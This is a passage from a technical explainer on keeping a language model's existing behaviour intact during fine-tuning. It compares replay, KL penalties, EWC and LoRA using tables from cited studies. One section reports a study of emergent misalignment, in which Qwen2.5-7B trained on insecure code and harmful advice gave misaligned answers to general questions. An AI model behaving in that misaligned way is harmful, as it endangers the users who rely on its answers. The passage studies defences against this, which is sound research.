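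Projecting ordinary fine-tuning updates may also fail to keep other behavior fixed. Springer and colleagues argue that training can move toward sensitive directions that a one-time projection missed.

### Replay and KL penalties on general prompts

Replay mixes earlier training data into the new data. In the running example, adding the input (0, 1, 1) with target 2.3 makes gradient descent end at (0.5, 0.5, 1.8), the same point the projection gives. Replay also measures the protected outputs again as the network changes, which a one-time projection does not do.

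*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning reduced forgetting considerably, even when that data made up only 1 percent of the training mix, or about 600,000 tokens in one run. The variety of the replayed text mattered. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its pretraining data, so Riemer and colleagues used public web text instead.

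A KL penalty compares the model's whole output distribution with the original model's, while replay supplies one continuation for each text. The choice of prompts is crucial because a penalty on task prompts directly opposes the change the developer wants, whereas one on general prompts conflicts with the task only through shared parameters. The closed-form optimum of a penalty on task prompts also covers only those prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to predict how its own answers would change, adding a KL penalty on ordinary chats to 1 percent of training samples. The model's behavior on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same.

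*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) applies the idea to models trained under one prompt prefix, such as a description of a character. The task loss doesn't constrain behavior under other prefixes, and without a penalty, the trained behavior spread to them. The paper adds a KL penalty under a reference prefix, or approximates it by training on responses sampled from the original model.

### What the methods keep and what they cost

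Kaplan and colleagues also compared several methods on their factual questions. Their KL penalty used the training questions themselves, but it tied the model to a copy that had first trained for one epoch on known facts, so it didn't oppose the question format. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
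| Penalty on distance from a partly trained copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| EWC, stronger penalty | 86.9 | 44.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| KL penalty toward the copy | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Even the strong EWC penalty kept fewer old facts than the KL penalty, and it prevented the model from learning most of the new ones. The researchers lacked the pretraining data, so they had to estimate the Fisher information from known facts in the training set. Better reference data might have improved EWC.

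Kaplan and colleagues attribute the advantage of the KL penalty to overlap between facts. They taught the model a million invented places, each paired with a country. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers. In their simplified model of memory, learning one fact changes another in proportion to the inner product of their keys, much as in the kernel formula. A penalty on distance does not account for this overlap, whereas a KL penalty preserves the probabilities of competing answers, which similar facts share. Restricting the KL penalty to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well, while using 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

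Riemer and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks. The table shows average changes on six general benchmarks and on a 100-point measure of similarity to the reference answers for the new task:

| Web texts per task example | KL strength β | General points lost | Task points gained |
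|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Without protection, losses grew with model size, from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest. Combining replay with a weak KL penalty removed over 80 percent of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. Eliminating the rest reduced the gain on that task by about 40 percent. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also favors replay, here during reinforcement learning. Mixing in data from an earlier training stage improved the model's predictions on such data. It also avoided the large loss in mathematics that came with strong retention under a KL penalty.

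Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested similar methods against emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. Learning the narrow behavior counts as success on the new task here. Averaged over the four datasets, the percentages of misaligned answers were:

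| Method | General questions | Training domain |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on changes in internal activations | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| 5% random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 |

The activation penalty had almost no effect. The KL penalty worked on general questions but nearly halved learning in the training domain. It also kept the model from learning an arithmetic task in which symbols such as plus and minus swapped meanings. Accuracy was 0 to 1 percent with the penalty and 30 to 38 percent without it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so it may seriously interfere with learning only when a task contradicts what the model already does.

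### Behavior that nobody listed

Kaczér and colleagues selected examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. The selection worked for insecure code even though the misaligned models were trained only on bad advice. Protection can therefore extend beyond the cases someone measured, but the researchers still had to know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

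In a linear model, fixing the predictions for a set of inputs also fixes the prediction for any weighted sum of those inputs, but doesn't guarantee any others. If a developer stores both (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) in the running example, the prediction for (0, 1, 0) can't change either, and training ends at (0.7, 0.3, 2). Storing (1, 0, 0) as well would fix every weight, so a developer can't protect everything and still have the model learn the task.

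With only (0, 1, 1) stored, (0.5, 0.5, 1.8) and (0.7, 0.3, 2) both fit the training example and preserve the stored prediction. Gradient descent reaches the first because it is closer to the starting point, but only the second leaves z unchanged. In real fine-tuning, too, preserving the tested behavior doesn't guarantee that other behavior stays fixed. None of Riemer and colleagues' six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so keeping the same scores on them doesn't show that the model still refuses.
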